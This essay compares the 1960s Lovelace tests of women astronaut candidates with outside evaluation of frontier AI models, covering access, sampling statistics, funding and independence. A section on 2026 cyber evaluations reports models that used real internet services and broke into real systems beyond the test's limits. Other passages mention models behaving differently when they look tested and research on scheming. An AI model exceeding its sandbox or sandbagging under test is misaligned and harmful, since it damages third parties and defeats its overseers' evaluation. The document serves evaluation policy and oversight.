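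The most interesting measurement is oxygen uptake at the end of the bicycle test. Cobb's absolute uptake was 10% below the lowest man's. Dividing uptake by weight gives a different result, and dividing it by body water gives a third.

| | 31 male candidates | 7 men selected | Cobb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final oxygen uptake (litres a minute) | 2.41 (range 1.90–2.84) | 2.60 (range 2.07–2.84) | 1.71 |
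| Weight (kg) | 73.4 | 75.3 | 55 |
| Uptake per kilogram (ml a minute) | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| Total body water (litres) | 41.3 | 41.5 | 27.8 |
| Uptake per litre of body water (ml a minute) | 58.4 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

Per kilogram, Cobb was about 5% below the typical candidate and 10% below the typical astronaut. Body water roughly indicates how much lean tissue someone has, because fat holds little water. By that measure, she was slightly above the typical candidate and slightly below the astronauts.

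The men's per-kilogram figures are approximate. They divide the clinic's published median uptake by its median weight, but the man with the median uptake was not necessarily the man with the median weight, so the result may differ from the true median per kilogram. The seven astronauts' "medians" may also be averages. The median of seven readings is one of those readings, and several of these figures have more decimal places than the readings seem to have had. The table also doesn't show whether Cobb's result came from February 1960 or from a later test. That July, the clinic reported that she had been exercising since February and that her latest results were excellent.

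Relative to body weight, Cobb's oxygen uptake was probably within the men's range, though not near the top of it. The lowest uptake among the men was 1.90 litres, and the lightest man weighed 60.9 kg. If the lightest man also had the lowest uptake, he used 31.2 ml per kilogram, practically the same as Cobb. If not, the man with the lowest uptake was heavier, and his figure per kilogram was almost certainly below hers.

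The right measure depends on the job. Climbing a ladder takes oxygen in proportion to body weight, while forcing open a heavy hatch takes a certain amount of strength, however small the person is. Mercury astronauts spent the flight strapped into a seat, so both measures were probably of little use to NASA for predicting who would fly the capsule well.

Bimm (2018), in *Anticipating the Astronaut*, argues that space medicine, which grew out of the military, took the male body as its norm and treated women's bodies as complicated variants. When the pilot Betty Skelton tried some of the tests in 1959 for a magazine feature, the Air Force's aviation medicine school had nothing in her size, and the photographs show her barefoot in a jumpsuit with the legs rolled up. Bimm's argument is a good reason for caution about the first row of the table, where a small woman looks unfit because the other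 columns contain only larger men. It applies less to the clinic's verdict on Cobb, since the bicycle ratings allowed for height and weight and the doctors passed her.

At Pensacola, the Navy tested her against the standards for men of military age. She walked uphill on a treadmill for five minutes, rested for five, and then ran up the same slope at seven miles an hour until she was exhausted, which took 140 seconds. Her score of 44 was "average". The officer in charge thought this was, if anything, too low, because her resting pulse was usually about 90 and a slower pulse might have improved her score. He judged her capacity for hard muscular work "entirely adequate".

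In its report, the clinic found Cobb's physical examination essentially normal and her performance on the exercise test good, and considered that she "would qualify for special missions". It recommended stress tests next, followed by a final overall evaluation.

### Did the women do better than the men?

People often claim that the women did better on the tests than the men selected to fly. In 2007, The Space Review found a version of this claim in a book review on the University of Wisconsin at Oshkosh's website, which said the women's scores had often exceeded the men's. Hardly anyone could have checked this, because the clinic had never published the women's physiological results.

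Ryan and colleagues later recovered some of the test data. Ulrich Luft, the physiologist who had run the bicycle tests for both sexes, had kept data that one of the three researchers could use. According to Cowing, the results showed that the four best women matched male pilots of the time. That is good evidence that some of the women were as fit as the men, but it compares only the best women with male pilots in general, so the average woman in the group was probably less fit than the men.

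The isolation tests, the usual evidence for women's superiority, cannot establish it because Cobb and the Mercury astronauts took different tests. Cobb floated in a tank of water at body temperature for nine hours and forty minutes. The astronauts sat in a dark, soundproof room for three hours, which was the full length of their test, so none of them could have scored more. Cobb herself contrasted the two times at the hearing. The tank was probably harder, because floating removes most of the sense of touch and weight that a person sitting in a room keeps. But nobody put the men in the tank, so we do not know how long they would have lasted.

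Shurley could compare Cobb only with other people who had used his tank. He wrote that no other woman had lasted six hours, and that Cobb ended the session herself with no sign that she had reached her limit. Cowing says the water was cold and the staff stopped the experiment, but Shurley's account is the better source because he ran it. The press release also places Cobb in the top 2% of all candidates of both sexes. It gives no basis for this ranking, and it is hard to see how anyone could have ranked the men and women together when they had taken different tests after Albuquerque.

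The results show that at least thirteen women could meet the medical standard NASA had used for its first astronauts, and that Cobb tolerated isolation extremely well. There is no good evidence that the women as a group did better than the men, but Lovelace didn't need to show that.

### Healthy enough for what?

Glenn told the subcommittee that the examinations mainly checked for physical problems and did not qualify "anybody for anything". He said his mother could probably pass the physical that the Washington Redskins gave their players before the season, but he doubted that she could play many games.

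The comparison was logically sound, although it was condescending to professional pilots and unfair to an examination much more demanding than a football team's. Oberg (2007), a writer on spaceflight, makes the same argument in *Early women's space medical screening veterans to be honored*. He writes that NASA used physical qualities at most to rule out men who fell short, not to choose the Mercury astronauts.

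The selection figures support his view. NASA eventually chose seven of the thirty-two men who went to Albuquerque, or 22%. The clinic eliminated one man, which left NASA choosing seven of thirty-one, or 23%. Passing the week of examinations therefore improved a man's chances of becoming an astronaut by less than one percentage point. A test that nearly everybody passes can identify the rare person who has a problem, but it cannot help much in choosing among the rest.

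*Medical Support of Man in Space* says that the doctors used the results from Albuquerque and Dayton to rank the men medically, and gave the ranking to the selection board. A very good result could therefore have counted in a man's favour, but this seems to have made little difference. Charles Donlan, who led the selection, recalled that the doctors had done their best to grade the men but had eliminated too few, so the board went back to technical qualifications. The NASA account describes the tests as largely "tests of tests", meant as much to learn what an astronaut should be like as to find defects in the candidates. Later selections dropped the stress tests.

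Cochran, who was less inclined than Cobb to make large claims, called the Albuquerque examinations "preliminary medical tests". Lovelace had told her that no woman had passed the Mercury astronaut tests, because many more checks would have had to follow. This was accurate, and it contradicted Cobb, who had said in almost the same words that she and the other twelve had passed them.

Cobb replied that the women had been unable to take the later tests, so they had not failed them. She asked how anyone could call women qualified or unqualified before they had a chance to show what they could do, and she pointed out that the Air Force was training fifty chimpanzees in New Mexico while women could not use the space flight simulators. She was right that the missing results were no evidence against the women, but Glenn was also right that the results they did have could not make them astronauts.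 Whether the women could do the job was therefore unknown. Cobb would have had a stronger case if she had said that the women had passed the first examination and then asked for the next one.

### What it means to find nothing in an AI model

An evaluator who searches an AI model for a dangerous ability and finds none is in a similar position to the doctors in Albuquerque when they found nothing wrong with a candidate. Donald Slayton, one of the seven Mercury astronauts, passed the examinations in Albuquerque and the stress tests in Dayton. According to NASA, flight surgeons grounded him in March 1962, two months before he was due to orbit the Earth, because of an irregularity in his heart. The doctors in 1959 may have missed it, or it may have developed later, and their clean result could not rule out either possibility.

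Finding a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than failing to find it. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network without help, the evaluator only has to make sure that the test was sound, for example that the solution was not in the model's training data. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool, stopped too soon or made too few attempts.

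Evaluators can easily underestimate how many attempts they need. If a model succeeds at a particular attack an average of once in every 50 tries, an evaluator who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures. After 150 tries, the chance is still about 5%, so 150 failures in a row allow the evaluator to be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 2%. That could be reassuring if each attempt is expensive or likely to alert the victim. But if a criminal can run the model 10,000 times, a success rate of 1% means about a hundred successful attacks.

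The same imaginary model shows how little a short test should change anyone's mind. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the model has this ability and an 80% chance that it has none. Ten failures would lower the first figure to 17%, and 150 would lower it to about 1%. A single genuine success would raise it to nearly 100%.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that attackers would use the model in the way the evaluator did. The second assumption is weaker. Better instructions, or a program that lets the model check its own work, might turn a success rate of almost zero into a high one. More runs of the original test would not reveal this. In a serious test for a dangerous ability, the evaluator therefore has to try to get the best performance out of the model, and should report how much time and money they spent trying.

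Refusals can also distort the result. Developers train their models to turn down requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a model may score zero on a test of these abilities because it refuses to answer. That score is useful evidence about the safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the model has the ability, which matters if somebody later finds a way around the refusals. An evaluator who wants to measure the ability needs a version of the model that does not refuse.

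The women also had a strong incentive to do well. Cobb wanted a high score on the bicycle test, so a poor result would have been fairly good evidence that she was unfit. But in a test for dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer, who may be able to release the model sooner. If the evaluator depends on the developer for advice, nobody who knows how to push the model to its limit has much reason to do so. A model might also behave differently when a task looks like a test, and its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

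### When the tested model is not the released one

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shows how much a test score can depend on the model's settings and version. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests models on puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation keeps 100 of these puzzles unpublished so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

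In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and the foundation tested it again. The released version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model used less computing power than the preview at every setting. OpenAI had also adapted it for products and had not trained it on the foundation's public puzzles, many of which had been used to train the preview. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results do not show how much each one contributed.

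The same thing could happen in a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking. If a safety framework had set its threshold at 60% on a test like this one, the preview would have crossed it and the released model would not, at least on the two settings that the foundation reported. Here the evaluator had tested the more capable version, so the mistake would have been on the side of caution. It is more dangerous when an evaluator tests an early version that falls below the threshold and the developer then trains it further, because the reassuring result doesn't cover the model people are using. Google's dispute with the Midas Project over Deep Think was about this problem.

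Lovelace had less reason than an outside AI evaluator to worry that his subject would change after a test. Cobb got fitter between February and July 1960, but she was still the same person, and the clinic could test her again. A developer can change a model much more between an outside test and its release, and may keep the same name.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by recording the exact model version, settings, tools and number of attempts, and by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which later changes would require a new test. After the release, the evaluator can run a sample of the original tasks on the public version. If the scores are close and the sample includes some of the hardest tasks, the earlier result probably still applies. If the new scores are clearly higher, the evaluator should withdraw any reassurance based on the old ones until someone repeats the full test.

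## Get access to the facilities or the model

By the summer of 1961 Lovelace had run every test his clinic could. The next stage needed centrifuges, pressure chambers and military aircraft, which belonged to the government. His project therefore depended on a favour from the Navy, and the Navy withdrew it.

### How the Pensacola tests fell through

Lovelace made his arrangements directly with the Navy's School of Aviation Medicine. Cobb went there first, partly so that the staff, who had never tested a group of women, could see what they would have to change. The school wired the Pentagon for permission to take her up in a Navy aircraft, explaining that it wanted to find out how women astronauts differed from men. The Pentagon joked that it would not pay for the project if the doctors did not already know the difference, but gave permission.

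After Cobb passed, Lovelace and the school agreed that the other twelve women would come about two months later for two weeks of tests. Cochran offered to pay their expenses, and the women arranged time off work. Then they learned that the tests had been cancelled. Cobb and Hart told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that they had two days' notice, while Weitekamp says it was a few days.

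Cobb tried to find out why. The staff at Pensacola told her that they were ready and still wanted to do the tests, but the Pentagon had canceled them. The Navy Department referred her to NASA, where she spent two days going from office to office. According to the printed record, she said NASA had refused to tell the Navy it had no requirement for the tests. She almost certainly meant the opposite, since she then said the tests had failed for lack of a piece of paper from NASA. She said money had not been the problem.

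In the military, a "requirement" is a formal need for which a service creates a programme and sets aside money, as Weitekamp explained to The Verge in *We fact-checked Mercury 13, Netflix's doc about NASA's first women astronaut trainees* (2018). No part of the government had a programme that would use women astronauts, so none had a requirement to test them.

Anfuso promised Cobb and Hart that NASA would explain the next day why the tests had been cancelled, but Low could explain only NASA's part. He said that one of the military services had committed itself to the tests and only later asked whether NASA had a requirement for them, and NASA said no. Low did not know why the service had scheduled or cancelled the tests, and he thought the military would have to answer that.

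Walter Riehlman, a New York Republican, offered Low a more respectable reason, that testing the women would have displaced tests of the regular astronauts. Low did not adopt this explanation, and it does not fit what the staff at Pensacola had told Cobb. Weis then asked whether NASA had thought the tests unnecessary even though someone else was paying for them. "This wasn't the question," Low replied. The service had asked only whether NASA needed women candidates, not whether it was interested in research on women.

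Low believed, but was not sure, that the exchange came before Alan Shepard's flight on 5 May 1961, although the women did not receive their telegrams until the summer. His account of what NASA was asked is more credible than his dating, because he gave it three times under questioning and it did not make the agency look especially good.

### Was there anything to cancel?

In The Space Review, Oberg argues that there was never a programme to cancel. By his account, the Navy asked Lovelace for a charge number, the code it needed to bill a government sponsor. Lovelace had no sponsor and stalled. The naval doctors, frustrated but still willing, called NASA, learned that the agency was not behind the tests, and told Lovelace to pay or cancel. Lovelace then cancelled the booking himself. But Launius, whom Oberg quotes, says the Navy cancelled after NASA told the Navy's flight surgeons that this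 was not a NASA project.

These accounts differ more in tone than in substance. An agency has no budget to charge without a requirement, so a charge number depends on a requirement. Weitekamp also holds that NASA neither started the project nor shut it down.

The offer to let Lovelace pay is harder to believe. Within about a year, Cobb said that money was not the obstacle, and Cochran, who was already covering the women's expenses, had married one of the richest men in America. If the Navy had named a price, Lovelace could have asked Cochran for the money. She might have refused, but Oberg cites no document showing that the Navy made the offer.

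Oberg is right that NASA had no women's programme, but a Navy school had agreed to test twelve women on set dates. Two of them had given up their jobs to be there, and the tests did not happen.

Launius also goes too far when he writes that appointing women never crossed the minds of NASA's leaders. The agency's administrator named Cobb a consultant in May 1961. A critic of Oberg, also writing in The Space Review, points to academic research on an internal struggle at NASA, from about mid-1961 to mid-1962, over what the agency should tell women. That struggle overlapped with the cancellation, but the overlap does not show that whoever answered the Navy meant to keep women out, or even knew that saying no would end the tests. The testimony also does not identify who in the Pentagon made the decision.

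Nobody stopped the tests because of a bad result. Cobb testified that her results at Oklahoma City and Pensacola had both won approval for research on more women. NASA stopped the tests by truthfully answering a narrow question, which shows that an institution can prevent evidence from being produced without rejecting any finding, and perhaps without intending to.

The missing tests then counted against the women. Cochran told the subcommittee that there were not yet enough findings to compare women with men for spaceflight, and that proof of women's fitness was lacking. Bimm found only one scientific publication from the project, a 1964 article by two Lovelace Foundation doctors. One of them, Robert Secrest, had told Cobb in 1960 that she had passed. The two doctors argued that menstruation would make women unreliable aboard a spacecraft, and cited old studies that linked it to crime and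 mental illness. Twelve sets of results from Pensacola might not have changed their minds, but would have given other doctors evidence to answer them with.

They would probably not have put a woman in space. Weitekamp thinks the real chance ended on 25 May 1961, when Kennedy committed the country to a moon landing. From then on NASA had a single goal, and flying a woman did not help achieve it.

Still, the Navy might have got a more useful answer by asking whether NASA objected to it finishing some medical research at a private donor's expense. NASA could hardly have said in 1961 that it needed women astronauts, but it might have agreed to that. Hart told the subcommittee that NASA's approval was perhaps all that was necessary. Anyone who borrows facilities for a test should find out early whose consent the owner will want, and try to get the request worded as one for permission.

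### What an AI evaluator can reach

Lovelace had no substitute for the Navy's equipment. An AI evaluator whom a developer turns away can still test the model without permission once it goes on sale, as any customer can. But customers get the most limited kind of access, and they get it only after the developer has decided to release the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can test | Who can withdraw it | Usual limits |
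|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model behaves for ordinary users, with all its filters in place | The developer, by closing the account or changing the product | Terms of use may forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. The evaluator can usually publish freely. |
| A programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model | Many repeated attempts on a named version, with the evaluator's own tools | The developer, by closing the account or retiring the version | Cost, caps on use, and similar terms |
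| Early access before release | Whether the model is dangerous while the developer can still hold it back | The developer, which need not grant access again | Days or weeks, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| A version with safeguards lowered | What the model can do when it does not refuse and no filter intervenes | The developer, or the evaluator if the test becomes unsafe | Secure premises, monitoring, and silence about dangerous details |
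| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims, and how it trains and monitors the model | The developer, document by document | Confidentiality, deletions, and sometimes the developer's approval of the report |

Models with published weights are an exception. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, and a competent evaluator can often remove the safeguards without asking the developer.

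The levels do not always come in this order. An evaluator may get a model with its safeguards lowered but no documents, or documents about a model that has been on sale for months. Each level also suits different questions. Someone worried that a chatbot encourages self-harm should start with the public product, because the filters are part of what users get. But running the model, even for a year, may not show whether the developer ignored warnings from its own staff.

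METR had access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks before their release in April 2025. That August it reported on GPT-5, which it had tested before release with access to some of the model's unedited reasoning and to information from OpenAI. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR was right to disclose this. Readers can't check whether OpenAI removed anything damaging, though the arrangement doesn't mean that it did.

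### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators seem to be getting less time with new models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some evaluators said they were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. They said they often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the cap lets an evaluator run five attempts at once, and each attempt at a long hacking task takes eight hours. The evaluator can then make 15 attempts a day, or 75 in five days. If all 75 fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the model succeeds less than about 3.9% of the time. Three weeks would allow 315 attempts and, if all of them failed, lower that figure to just under 1%. These figures are for a single task, and an evaluator who spread the 75 attempts over 25 tasks would have only three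 for each.

Good tests have also become more expensive. The leading models now score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators learn little from the results, and harder tests use far more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed this concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

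Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines and limited connections to developers giving access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." This is more worrying than a shortage of time, because an evaluator who fears losing access to the next model has a reason to ask for less and to phrase the report gently, even without a threat from the developer. Lovelace was in a similar position when he stalled the Navy, if Oberg is right that he did, because he had nothing to offer in exchange for the favour.

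Longer access before release might not be enough either. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or the company's own tests, before any customer sees it. If he is right, evaluators would have to start during training. This would ease the rush before release but require deeper access than most developers now give, while the model is still changing from week to week.

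### When a test reaches the real internet

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A model with its safeguards lowered is more dangerous in the wrong hands, and every outside organisation that can use it gives a thief another way to reach it. Early access shows evaluators how good a model is and when it will be released, and the same evaluators often work with the developer's competitors. Internal documents can contain methods that cost a great deal to develop.

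Since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to cite accidents. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) published *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, which describes two cases in which models went beyond the limits of an outside test.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran one of the tests. It built imitation networks for models to attack, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and gave the models real internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It did not tell them clearly what they could do with that access. Some of them used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the imitation networks. The institute counted 19 such events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The test began on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute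 contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

Irregular, a security company, ran the other test. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused its tests, and the owners of affected systems were told.

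In both cases the evaluator's setup was at fault, and OpenAI could fairly complain that the British institute took six days to tell it. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July during the company's own safety testing, so keeping evaluations in-house would not remove the danger. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and better monitoring would all help, but he doubts that anyone, whether a developer or an outside evaluator, can build an environment that will contain something much smarter than they are.

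The British test also shows a drawback of better isolation. The institute allowed internet access to make the test realistic. Cutting it off would have prevented these events, but a model that needed an outside tool might then have failed because it lacked the tool, and so looked safer than it was. A compromise would be to supply the tools in advance and let the models reach only a short list of outside addresses.

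OpenAI responded by promising to review how it handles outside testing. The review would cover how the company judges requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, when a test must stop, and how quickly evaluators must report an incident. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and most of the list is good practice. But a company that assesses each request can also refuse the ones it finds awkward, and if it refused on security grounds, there would be no finding to dispute.

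An evaluator can guard against this by agreeing in writing, before the test, on who may stop it and why. It can also keep the right to say publicly that it asked for something and did not get it. Cobb and Hart could tell Congress that their tests had been cancelled, but a strict confidentiality agreement might prevent an evaluator from saying even that.

### Rules for people who test without asking

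Researchers can test a public model without an invitation or help from the company that developed it, but they may be breaking the developer's terms. Safety researchers often have to try to bypass the safeguards, which can look just like an attack to the company. The company can close a researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

The position paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a remedy in 2025 that borrows from software security. Researchers would follow agreed rules for testing and report each flaw on a standard form, with enough detail about the system and the flaw for the developer to reproduce it and judge its urgency. In return, developers would open disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise legal protection to anyone who followed the rules in good faith.

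The paper also calls for shared channels that would pass a report to everyone it affects. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. The person who finds it may now have to work out whom to tell and contact each company separately. Irregular faced roughly this problem in July 2026, when it had to notify several developers about incidents in the same test environment.

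The legal protection would probably do the most good for the least money, since the company only has to promise not to punish people who are helping it. But good faith is hard to define. A developer that sees an account probing for weapons advice cannot tell who is behind it, and requiring a form would not settle the matter because a criminal could fill one in. Agreed rules help because they let the company judge what the person did, such as whether they stopped once the flaw was clear and kept the dangerous details private.

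Developers have adopted parts of this. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for finding a general way around its safeguards against weapons advice. That July OpenAI offered the same sum for a single method of getting its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It chose the participants from applicants and invited experts, and made them sign confidentiality agreements. After the accidents of 2026, OpenAI also promised to bring government institutes, evaluators and rival companies together to agree on safer testing. Irregular began writing a guide to containment.

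The rewards are useful, but they cover the flaws that the companies already worry about most. A nurse who noticed that a chatbot gave worse medical advice in Swahili than in English could not have claimed either reward.

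## Decide who pays and who counts as independent

Cobb told the subcommittee that taxpayers had paid nothing to find thirteen women who could pass the astronauts' medical examinations. That was true of the examinations in Albuquerque, but the Veterans' Administration and the Navy had helped with her later tests, and Weitekamp writes that the project had begun inside the Air Force. The project's leading figures all had ties to the institutions they needed to persuade, though some of those ties helped more than others.

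### Lovelace's two roles

Lovelace tested the women at his own foundation while he chaired NASA's committee on life sciences. *Ad Astra per Aspera* (American Scientist, 2004), a former astronaut's review of three histories of the period, calls the foundation NASA's "de facto medical clinic".

The evidence was stronger in one way because the same clinic had examined the men. NASA could not easily say that the women had taken an easier test or that the examiners didn't know what to look for. An unconnected hospital would have had to prove that its test was as hard and its examiners knew what to look for.

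It also meant that Lovelace was testing his own idea on volunteers he had invited. His clinic would have been the obvious contractor if the government had started a women's programme. None of this shows that he distorted the results, and about a third of the women did not pass. But hardly any of the data was published at the time, so outsiders had to trust him.

Lovelace's position at NASA probably misled the women more than it influenced the agency. According to American Scientist, his letters to them were encouraging but somewhat ambiguous, and some of the women, especially Cobb, mistook NASA's politeness for a commitment. All three histories conclude that NASA never seriously considered making them astronauts. An evaluator who also advises a developer should tell everyone involved which role they are writing in.

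Lovelace was not among the six witnesses in July 1962, and none of the six was a doctor. Cochran had telephoned Lovelace the night before she testified to ask about Slayton's heart. The subcommittee may never have invited him, or he may not have wanted to argue with NASA in public, since he chaired one of its committees. In his absence, the members had to question a test subject and a donor about his work.

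### Cobb as subject, advocate and consultant

Cobb said she had been "sort of drafted" as the women's spokesman. Her advocacy is a reason to doubt some of her claims, but not the clinic's measurements, since enthusiasm couldn't have raised her oxygen uptake above what her body could manage. She told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that women resisted radiation better than men, and that scientists had found them less susceptible to loneliness, heat, cold and pain. None of this came from her tests. She seems to have been wrong about radiation. *The First Female Dry Immersion (NAIAD-2020)* cites research that found women more susceptible than men to both radiation and space motion sickness.

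She could also be careful about claims she had no evidence for. Fulton pressed her to say that women flew as safely as men and told her he was trying to support her. She agreed that she knew of no difference, but added, "I don't have anything to back it up with."

Jerrie Cobb's tie to NASA gave her a reason to be tactful but no influence. The agency swore her in as a consultant in June 1961, yet did not give her a quick answer about the cancelled Pensacola tests. A year later she told the subcommittee that no other part of the government had given the women a hearing. But she also said that she did not want to criticise anyone and "would like very much to work with NASA".

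### What Cochran paid for, and what she said

Accounts differ on how much Cochran paid. Weitekamp writes that she covered all the women's testing expenses, but Cobb testified that she had paid for "many" of the women. Some popular accounts credit her husband, the financier Floyd Odlum. Cochran herself told the subcommittee, "I donated the funds for these women to have the medical examinations." Weitekamp and Cobb could both be right if Weitekamp means all the women tested after Cobb. Cobb took the examinations first, and Cochran said she had nothing to do with bringing her in.

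The natural worry about Cochran's money is that she had been Lovelace's friend since 1940 and wanted the women to do well. Yet she used her testimony to argue against acting on the results. She said there had been no discrimination, intentional or actual, against women in general or against her. She argued that the agencies running the space effort should decide whether to include women, and should consider whether doing so would speed up the programme, slow it down or make it more expensive. She saw no present need for women because there were plenty of experienced male pilots.

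She also said NASA should not select any woman as a trainee unless it selected a sizeable group at the same time, so that doctors could establish norms for women instead of measuring "one or a few". She proposed a separate research programme in which women, including some who were not pilots, would take every available test on the ground. They would be aged from 18 to about her own age. At different points she asked for a minimum of 50 women and a maximum of 150 or 200, and she thought a dozen or more might emerge ready for astronaut training. When Weis asked whether the twelve women should finish their tests first, Cochran said they could join the larger programme, but that twelve was too small a group to start with.

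She had a point statistically. If none of thirteen women shows a particular hidden weakness, doctors can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 21% of similar women have it. If none of a hundred shows it, that upper limit falls to about 3%. The difference would matter to an agency that planned to recruit women regularly.

But NASA could decide about one woman without knowing about women in general. A doctor would learn more about Cobb's heart by examining it than by examining 200 others. NASA had chosen its first seven astronauts from 32 test pilots without requiring a survey of ordinary men. And testing a larger group couldn't reveal a weakness that appears only in weightlessness, since all the tests would be on the ground.

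Women eventually flew without the norms. *Comprehensive assessment of physiological responses in women during the ESA dry immersion* counts 78 women among the 628 people who had travelled to space by December 2022. According to the NAIAD study, researchers still had not fully studied the differences between the sexes, partly because so few women had flown. It also describes a 2005 experiment in Toulouse, among the most extensive of its kind, in which 24 women spent 60 days in bed with their heads tilted down to imitate some effects of weightlessness. That was fewer than half of Cochran's minimum number of volunteers. Cochran's plan was a good research proposal, but requiring its results before selecting any women could have kept them out well past 1978.

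Her argument about cost was weaker. She said that her wartime programme had lost about 40% of its women, which she blamed on marriage, and that training a pilot was too expensive to waste. Qualifying one person to fly a B-47 bomber had cost $144,000 in 1956. But when Riehlman asked how many women had washed out, she again said about 40%, and added that the men's rate had been slightly higher. She may have been mixing up two different rates. If the men's rate was in fact higher, though, her programme's record was no reason to consider women a worse investment.

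Cochran's motives may have been partly personal. According to a review in American Scientist, two of the three books, by Martha Ackmann and Stephanie Nolen, describe an intense rivalry between Cochran and Cobb, in which the reviewer sees a drive for power and status. But Cochran had given the head of the Army Air Forces much the same advice in 1942, when Cobb was about eleven, telling him to keep the women pilots civilian until they had shown how well they flew as a group. According to Weitekamp, she also kept appealing for a new women's testing project for years after the hearings, which would be strange if she had only wanted to stop Cobb.

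The wartime precedent should have made her less confident in this approach. By her own account, the women had proved satisfactory, but Congress narrowly defeated a bill to make them part of the military.

Jacqueline Cochran's money probably didn't distort the medical findings, but it made her a more persuasive witness. She reminded the House subcommittee members several times that she had paid for the examinations, and one of them praised her "very objective statement". Anyone who accepts money for an evaluation should therefore settle in advance who will speak publicly about what the results mean.

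### How AI evaluators get their money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators of AI models mostly rely on a mixture of donations and payments from developers. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends, including METR and Apollo Research, but it discusses the problems openly.

METR has stayed furthest from developers' money. Its donors include foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* explains that it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. This rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it would accept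 donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from the developers, who could withdraw it. It also competes with them for staff, and Barnes wrote that the developers' rapidly rising pay made hiring difficult. An evaluator who may later want a job at a developer has a conflict of interest that no rule about donations will remove.

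Access creates a further conflict, as METR admits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves or drop out without METR saying so, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also writes that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about all this is a safeguard. But it had taken no fee from any of the four companies, so refusing fees is not enough to make an evaluator independent.

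Donors can also distort the work, most simply by deciding which risks get studied. Disclosure helps if it includes amounts, because readers can then see how heavily an organization depends on one donor. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's page names its donors but gives no amounts.

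Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers or users, takes the opposite view on fees. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator who hopes for a repeat contract may still go easy on a client.

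The rules predate January 2026, when Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a for-profit company with outside investors and a separate product team (Apollo Research, 2026). It now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. An alarming evaluation could help sell the tool, and Apollo would not want to offend a developer that buys it. The published rules cover grants and investments but not product sales. Apollo has reserved two board seats, one of them for when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. These directors should help with large decisions, but a board is unlikely to notice that a sentence in a report has been softened.

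OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator, in money or in credits, and some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results. It also publishes contract extracts, which are more worrying than the fees. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval before they publish, as METR did for its GPT-5 report, and under one extract both the evaluators' own work and the terms of the agreement are OpenAI's confidential information. Another extract allows noncommercial publication of findings from a model that OpenAI has already released. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An evaluator who had to choose would do better to take the fee and keep the right to publish than to refuse the fee and give up that right.

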